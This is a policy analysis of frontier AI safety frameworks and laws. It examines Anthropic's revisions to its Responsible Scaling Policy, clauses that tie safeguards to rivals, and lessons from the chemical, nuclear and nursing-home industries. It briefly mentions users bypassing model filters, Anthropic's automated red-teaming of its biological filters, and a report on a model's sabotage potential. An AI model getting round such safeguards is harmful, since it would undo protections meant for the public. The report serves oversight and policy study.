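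xAI had a framework throughout and did worse. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether its models can automate AI research. They also found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold with a decision about release. In that situation a threshold is just a number in a document.

No company in the index, even the leading ones, had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. A minimum standard that required only what the best companies do now would therefore require neither.

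The clearest evidence that frameworks lead to stronger safeguards comes from the leading developers. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out help with biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for its weights and stronger defences against attempts to bypass its safeguards. There is no similar public record for the companies that first published around the Paris deadline. Their models may not have reached a dangerous level, or the companies may not have tested well enough to find out, or they may have acted without saying so.

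Having a framework is a poor guide to how safely a company's products behave. In the current harms domain, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no framework, each got a C-. Meta, which has one, got a D-. xAI, which also has one, got an F, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. The domain combines safety benchmarks with privacy, past incidents and military work, so it doesn't test safeguards against catastrophe.

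### Whether the rules caused the changes

There is fairly good evidence that shared standards caused companies to publish. Seven companies published around the same date, and OpenAI says it wrote a later document to meet legal requirements. There is much less evidence that the standards affected testing and safeguards.

The five companies that scored lowest in the winter index allow a simple comparison. SB 53 covers Meta, according to Brookings, and probably xAI, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. It probably doesn't cover Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Between the two editions, Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52, an average loss of 0.15. The three Chinese companies lost 0.30 on average. The smaller average loss for Meta and xAI is some evidence that the law helped, but it rests on two companies that moved in opposite directions, and the Chinese companies differ from them in many other ways.

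Meta may have improved for other reasons. Large customers may have asked for more evidence of safety, though none of these studies measured what customers wanted. Meta may also have been responding to a jury verdict against it over children's safety, which awarded $375 million, but xAI also had a serious public scandal and its grades fell. Meta may instead have been preparing for EU enforcement, which is at least as plausible an explanation as California's law. The AI Act binds Meta even though it hasn't signed the Code, and Meta revised its framework four months before the AI Office could impose fines.

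Nobody can tell from these scores whether Mistral, which is based in the EU and came last, has improved, because the index had never graded it before. Its rank therefore doesn't show that strict rules fail to lift the weakest developers. The EU Code also has signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office, so a developer might have an unpublished framework that regulators can read. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

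## Whether the developers that did most have pulled back

If shared minimum standards flatten safety practice, we would expect the companies with the strongest practices to lower them towards the minimum. Anthropic is the obvious company to check because it published the first safety framework and scored highest in both Stelling and colleagues' comparison and the AI Safety Index. In February 2026, about eight weeks after California's law took effect, it dropped its best-known promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also changed their pledges.

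### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy's central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build a model but could not yet meet the safety requirements for that model's level.

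Anthropic later broadened the escape clause in its promise. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted government authorities first. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

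Anthropic also changed what the safety levels required. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, according to its log of changes, it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic said the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the model's filters, which insider theft hardly affects. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 and had to meet the standard.

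### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table draws on that text and on GovAI's comparison of the old and new versions.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or release, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
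| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own requirement at a higher safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold; the written case is a recommendation to the industry |
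| Public reporting | Reports on single models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The recommendation on weights roughly matches Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by state-level attackers.

GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy was already conditional, but started from stronger future safeguards than the new one. The old policy's escape clause let Anthropic lower those safeguards if rivals fell short. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what a rival is doing, because the weaker requirement now stays in place instead of the stronger one.

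In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. In each Risk Report, it estimates the danger that remains after safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will openly grade its progress toward them.

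The change to the threshold for AI research came at a convenient time for Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the old threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The rewrite then removed the threshold before any model had officially crossed it.

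Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, is the current text, according to a policy page that Anthropic updated on 2 December. It keeps the division between company plans and industry recommendations. The revisions since February have moved in both directions:

- Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.
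- Version 3.3 applies the threshold for novel biological weapons to damage comparable to COVID-19, where the earlier text required damage far beyond it. But a model must now substitute for scarce experts, where significant help to a team was previously enough.
- Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. It must also disclose when it has redacted the public version.

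Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat a model as crossing it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI contributions plausibly double the pace of progress. The second condition requires progress to accelerate. If AI tools keep the pace constant when it would otherwise have halved, the model doesn't meet that condition, even though the pace is twice what it would have been without them.

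### The document that California can enforce

None of this changed Anthropic's duties under SB 53, which apply to its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had put its promise to pause and its plans for stronger security in its voluntary policy, so the law did not hold the company to the pause, its most demanding promise. Including the promise in the compliance framework might not have preserved it either, since Anthropic could have revised that document too.

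The voluntary policy isn't stricter in every respect. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the legal minimum kept them in Anthropic's written commitments.

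### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic wasn't the only developer to make its safeguards depend on other companies. Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six explicitly or implicitly referred to rivals' models when judging risk.

| Company | When the idea appeared | What the framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
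| Anthropic | 2023, broadened in October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded that September | It might adjust security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
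| Meta | February 2025 | A model was critical only if the threat wouldn't occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counted help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had this language in their first frameworks, so including it wasn't a retreat from an earlier promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published earlier versions without it.

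OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which remained in use in 2026, lets the company take rivals' safeguards into account, as does the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework. The AI Safety Index found that four developers, including Meta, had weakened their pledges to pause.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in your own may cost a lot and protect nobody. But a company that relies on this argument must make three difficult judgements, according to Williams and colleagues:

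1. **The rival's model has passed the danger threshold.** Developers struggle to judge this even for their own models. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, it still hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them.
2. **The rival lacks equivalent safeguards.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not be able to detect them from a model's behaviour.
3. **Lowering your own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.** For misuse, this requires criminals to know about the rival's model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both. Accidents may rise with the number of users exposed, whatever rivals do.

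The frameworks don't explain how companies would make these judgements, and competitive pressure could bias them all in the same direction.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each developer is right that its own increase is small. In the invented example below, five developers each begin with a 1% yearly chance that their model contributes to a catastrophe. One after another, each accepts a risk 5% higher than the previous developer's and considers the difference small.

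| Developer | Yearly risk it accepts | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 1.10% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 1.16% | 5% | 16% |
| D | 1.22% | 5% | 22% |
| E | 1.28% | 5% | 28% |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five models contributes to a catastrophe rises from 4.9% to 5.7% a year. After a second round on the same terms, E accepts 1.63%, and after a third it accepts 2.08%, more than double the original level. Nobody approves an increase of more than 5% over the previous developer's level. Comparing every decision with the original 1% would show how much the increases add up.

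OpenAI's clause would prevent this sequence, because it requires the company to remain more protective than the rival and to announce any adjustment. It could still allow safety standards to fall towards those of the least careful developer. If four developers each accept a 1% yearly risk and a fifth accepts 2%, the four could move to just under 2% and each remain slightly safer than the fifth. The combined yearly risk would rise from 5.9% to almost 9.6%. OpenAI also promises not to increase overall risk meaningfully, which should rule this out, but only if the company can measure the effect.

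Regulators haven't clearly barred developers from removing safeguards because of rivals. Williams and colleagues say the EU Code appears to let developers compare their security risks with those of openly available models, and that its position on other safety risks is less clear. Courts may be less forgiving, because a company that recognises a danger, adds a safeguard and then removes that safeguard because of a rival would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

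Williams and colleagues analyse what the clauses permit, and give no example of a company using one to weaken a safeguard.

### Clauses that match rivals upwards

Anthropic's current policy replaces the old escape clause with promises that depend on rivals in a different way. The third row below shows a case that those promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay a model? |
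|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Every rival with a comparable model can make such an argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes |
| Some rival with a comparable model can't make it | Nothing specific | No |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

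Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. They also depend on Anthropic finding clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it warns that it will often lack enough information. A single careless rival with a comparable model would release Anthropic from the promise in the second row.

The promise to copy better safeguards is easier to trigger, because it applies even if only one rival has them. GovAI calls it a valuable addition and encourages other companies to adopt it. It could spread improvements as long as companies disclose their safeguards in enough detail for others to copy. But Anthropic promises only to try, and only where matching the rival costs about the same or less.

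### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This matches the column of the earlier payoff table in which the floor binds only developer A, because Anthropic had set itself a demanding floor and no law imposed an equivalent one on its rivals.

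On this account, Anthropic pulled back because the shared minimum standards were too weak. This explanation supports the case for stronger standards more than the claim that minimum standards lead the most careful developers to do less. The American laws don't set a level of safeguards, so Anthropic couldn't rely on them to make a rival stop at the same point.

One weakness of this explanation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". The policy's main designer, Holden Karnofsky (2026), also gives a different emphasis. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published with the new version, he writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

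The most serious flaw was in the requirement for the next levels of security. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The requirement also distorted risk assessment, because finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have been extremely burdensome for the company. Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much such a finding could depend on judgement.

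Karnofsky doesn't regard the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's official reasoning. But Karnofsky accepts in the essay that slowing down might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry could be relied on to slow down too. Rivals' behaviour therefore matters in both accounts, though Karnofsky is much less hopeful that anyone can change it.

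The idea that SB 53 caused the retreat fits the evidence less well. By February 2026, Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the effort began months before the law passed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added their clauses about rivals by April 2025. Fear of fines is a poor explanation too, because it should make companies remove precise promises from their legally binding documents first, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from a voluntary one. The law could still have made the decision easier by giving Anthropic a respectable minimum to point to, although neither the company nor Karnofsky gives that as a reason.

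Financial interest is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't depend on shared minimum standards. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that people were overlooking the personal fortunes Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public, which it did in November 2026. Pausing for years would have been very costly for a company preparing to sell shares, though that doesn't prove the stated reasons are false.

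### Approval, doubts and lost trust

GovAI's commentators were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause later, or drop it openly. They preferred the third, because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also valued the new reports, especially those on internal models, because no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

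GovAI mainly worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release won't get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must commission an outside review only in narrow circumstances. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made other promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for rivals.

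GovAI also thought that Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for. The company has since asked for more regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported one such proposal in June 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company content with the existing minimum would have little reason to ask for a higher one, though proposing rules is much easier than pausing development.

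The harshest critics care more about what Anthropic let people believe than about whether the old promise was wise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said so. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the original policy, replied to critics that its strategy had depended on turning such policies into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

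Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but credits it for admitting this before it reached the point of having to pause. As a result, rivals and governments will probably put less faith in the next voluntary promise from any developer. The weakened pledges that the AI Safety Index recorded are consistent with GovAI's fear that other companies would follow Anthropic's example, but they don't establish that any did.

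### Lower promises and the safeguards in use

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a weaker promise about future safeguards, but GovAI found that it didn't lower any of the company's existing mitigations. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters for dangerous requests, access controls and security for its model weights.

Some safeguards have become stronger since the rewrite. One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals was to develop an internal method for breaking through its chemical and biological filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of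 bounties on its biological filters between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own success, but it had published the goal and deadline beforehand.

The largest piece of evidence is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the move as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

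Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then chose to pause anyway, with no law requiring it to. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that leading developers fall back to the legal minimum. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss for safety. Six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old security requirement might demand, and the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

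Promises can still affect later practice. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the original policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The requirement gave them a common goal and a reason to meet it. The next security level didn't have that effect, because its goals were so daunting that staff could only choose between long shots and gradual improvements, and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

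Anthropic's retreat therefore removed a requirement that, by Karnofsky's account, wasn't producing much work. It also removed the consequence of failing to meet that requirement, so if a future model crosses the threshold for novel biological weapons while the company's security is still below RAND's Level 4, Anthropic can release it without breaking its policy. A Risk Report that records both the crossed threshold and the security shortfall would be the first clear sign that weakening the commitment had reduced protection.

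## What shared floors did to companies in other industries

AI developers have had a shared floor for only two and a half years, and it covers most of the leading companies outside China, so there are few similar companies to compare them with. Other industries have had shared floors for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of covered plants with similar plants that were not covered. Some of their results bear directly on whether a floor improves the worst performers or lets the best ones relax.

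### Chemical companies that set their own targets

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. A few years later the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices that companies had to organise, without specifying the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

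Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. The Seoul commitments work in much the same way, with even less reporting.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a plant as dirty only if it emitted more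 than similar plants.

Members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it was unlikely to detect much. King and Lenox are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement.

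Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, a floor could raise practice across an industry even when a comparison of members with non-members shows no benefit.

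King and Lenox also found that dirty firms tended to improve faster than clean ones in the following year. Part of this may be chance, since a plant with an accidental spill looks bad that year and better the next. Chance may also explain part of the improvement when an AI developer scores badly in one safety ranking and higher in the next.

The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. A company that was struggling to reduce its pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members.

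### Cleaner plants did worse

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove the effect of companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care. Companies join as a whole, but pollution happens at individual plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey helps persuade Dow Chemical to join, a Dow plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The study focused on differences in membership that came from such outside causes, so it could compare member plants more fairly with similar plants elsewhere.

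The sample covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership had no statistically significant effect on toxic air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Using a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two researchers later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across that sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

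Membership tended to increase pollution most at plants that had been relatively clean, while the dirtiest plants may have improved a little. Among members, the study found a significant increase in 2,459 plant-years (one plant observed for one year) and a significant reduction in only 77. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a shared floor flattening practice, and it found very little improvement at the dirtiest plants to offset that.

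Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think that some companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. According to King and Lenox, this could work because a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders, and because a member can say after an accident that it was following accepted practice. Both ideas appeared earlier as reasons an AI developer might settle at the legal minimum.

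The study used the number of employees as a stand-in for output, so a plant that automated its work would seem to pollute more per unit, although other measures gave similar results. If non-members copied cleaner methods that members had invented, the comparison would understate the programme's benefits. The findings apply to the years when nobody outside the member companies had to verify what they did.

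### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and uses a similar method to account for companies' choice to join. It estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Pairing members with similar non-members also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

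One plausible reason for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, while toxic emissions mostly harm neighbours. An accident at one chemical firm also hurts other firms, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this damage grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members therefore had two selfish reasons to prevent accidents. Similarly, some AI safeguards protect a developer's customers, while others protect strangers.

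The gains may not have continued. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar analysis to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme worked only in its early years or that the rest of the industry had caught up. If other companies caught up by copying members, the shared floor worked, but comparing members with non-members would no longer show its effect.

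### What outside certification added

The programme's critics had good reason to want outside checks. In 1992 a public-interest group telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association added a review by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

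In 2002 the association announced a stronger check. From 2005, members had to have accredited auditors inspect their headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after third-party certification began, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either.

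The auditors checked that a company had a management system and was making progress with it, but the programme set no level for emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals of its own. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an early draft of the emissions study, give another possible explanation. Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. By then non-members had to do most of the same things, so there was less for certification to change. Some members wanted to be seen doing more than the minimum and had started to distinguish themselves from the programme, because it gave them no way to show this.

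These studies can't completely isolate the effect of certification, because the association also introduced a new security code in 2002 and a new management system in 2003, and both could have affected members at about the same time. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't prove there was none, particularly for something as infrequent as an accident.

Illinois's compliance audit will be similar, so it may do little if a developer's framework itself asks for little.

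### A certificate that plants chose to earn

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. A facility that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to show that its pollution has fallen. Facilities may declare their own compliance, but the organisation behind the standard strongly encourages outside audits, and certified facilities undergo a new audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

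Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certified facilities obeyed the law better. They studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. The average facility was out of compliance with air pollution rules for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001, or about 2.7 months. After adjusting for each facility's earlier record and its reasons for joining, they estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months over the two years. The uncertainty range for that reduction runs from about a week to nearly three and a half months.

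Government regulators decided whether a facility was in compliance, which makes the measure harder to manipulate than a company's own report. But the measure can't show improvement by a facility that already always obeyed the law, so the study doesn't measure practice above the floor. The timing is also imprecise, because a facility certified in late 2001 counted as certified for a two-year period that was almost over. The correction for facilities' reasons for joining relies partly on the assumption that emissions affect compliance only by making a facility more likely to seek a certificate.

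Evidence on pollution itself is mixed. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which certified facilities cut emissions more than others, and another in which certification was not clearly linked to lower emissions. Since Responsible Care modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, the type of audit probably doesn't explain why the results for the two programmes differ. But facilities sought the ISO certificate voluntarily, while Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including those that saw no value in it. The studies also measured different things, and a company may find it easier to keep its permits in order than to cut emissions.

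### Plants that had to write their own plans

State rules on pollution prevention are a closer precedent for the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In the early 1990s, fourteen states required manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) calls this management-based regulation, because the law sets neither the result a company must achieve nor the method it must use. A plant could replace a solvent, recycle it or store it more carefully. SB 53 leaves similar choices to AI developers.

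Bennear followed about 31,000 plants over time and compared those subject to these planning rules with those in other states. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to produce less waste. The improvement seems to have faded about six years after a state introduced its rules.

A planning duty can work without a target if managers haven't looked for savings. For example, a plant might lose $50,000 worth of solvent a year through a leaking valve that would cost $5,000 to replace, and nobody notices because nobody has to add up the losses. Once the law makes someone add them up, the plant replaces the valve to save money. After the plant has made the cheap repairs, fewer savings are left for the next plan, which would explain why the effect fades. The same reasoning suggests that planning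 does little about a harm that costs the company nothing.

States differed in other ways that might have affected pollution. Those that passed planning laws may already have had stronger public pressure or stricter inspectors. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* partly addresses this by using the different dates on which states adopted prevention programmes, and it finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases.

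All these studies rely on what plants report, and an earlier version of the same paper warns that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. An inspection might lead one plant to pollute less and another to report emissions it had previously left out. AI incident reports will have the same problem, because a developer that reports more incidents after a law takes effect may have become less safe or more willing to disclose them.

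The AI laws are stricter than at least some of the planning rules. California's penalties give AI developers an incentive to promise less. Plants in Massachusetts didn't have that incentive, because the state required them to write a plan but not to carry it out.

### Nuclear operators under each other's eyes

The strongest case for an industry-run floor comes from American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes its work in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

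Companies ran their own nuclear plants, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams of experienced engineers, including some from other companies, to inspect each one. INPO then rated the plant and showed the ratings to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew how badly it was run.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, backed these inspections, so an operator that ignored its peers could lose the right to run its plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of an operator, and that in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

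Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history of the institute, with no comparison group because every American nuclear operator joined. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. King and Lenox add that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited economic competition among them. Most nuclear operators sold electricity to customers who couldn't switch supplier, so they lost little by helping another operator improve.

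*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of Andrew King's research, lists three things that effective programmes tend to have: pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a way for members to revise the rules. INPO had unusually strong forms of the first two. Responsible Care had no impartial checks until 2005, and the studies of certification suggest that those checks weren't enough by themselves.

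### Nursing homes and child care

Nursing home staffing rules set a number, so it is easier to see which homes were above the floor and which were below it. From 2000, California required homes to provide at least 3.2 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Jordan Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, compared homes that had to hire staff to reach the minimum with homes that already met it. The homes below the minimum hired more staff, mainly nurse aides, who have much less training than registered nurses. Matsudaira found little sign that their residents became healthier as a result.

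That design can't easily show whether the better-staffed homes cut back, because it uses them as the comparison group. If they had cut staffing by 2% while the worse-staffed homes raised it by 8%, the gap would have narrowed by ten points, just as it would if the worse-staffed homes had raised staffing by 10% and the better-staffed homes had stayed the same. A study of flattening needs a comparison group that the floor doesn't affect.

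*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Min Chen and David Grabowski, 2015) followed homes in California and Ohio. The minimum standards increased total nursing hours per resident by 5% on average. But professional nurses worked a smaller share of those hours, and homes also cut staff the standards didn't count, such as cleaners and kitchen workers.

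The rule counted an hour of a registered nurse's time the same as an hour of an aide's. In the invented example below, a nurse costs $36 an hour and an aide $12, and a home reaches the minimum without spending more.

| Hours per resident per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Aides | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Daily cost per resident | $55.20 | $55.20 |

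The home now complies, but its residents see a registered nurse less often. Chen and Grabowski nevertheless found fewer citations for severe failings and improvements in certain health conditions, so the extra hours may have helped patients more than the loss of skill hurt them. An AI rule that counted tests would encourage the same substitution, because a developer could replace one demanding trial of whether its model helps people make a weapon with twenty easy multiple-choice tests.

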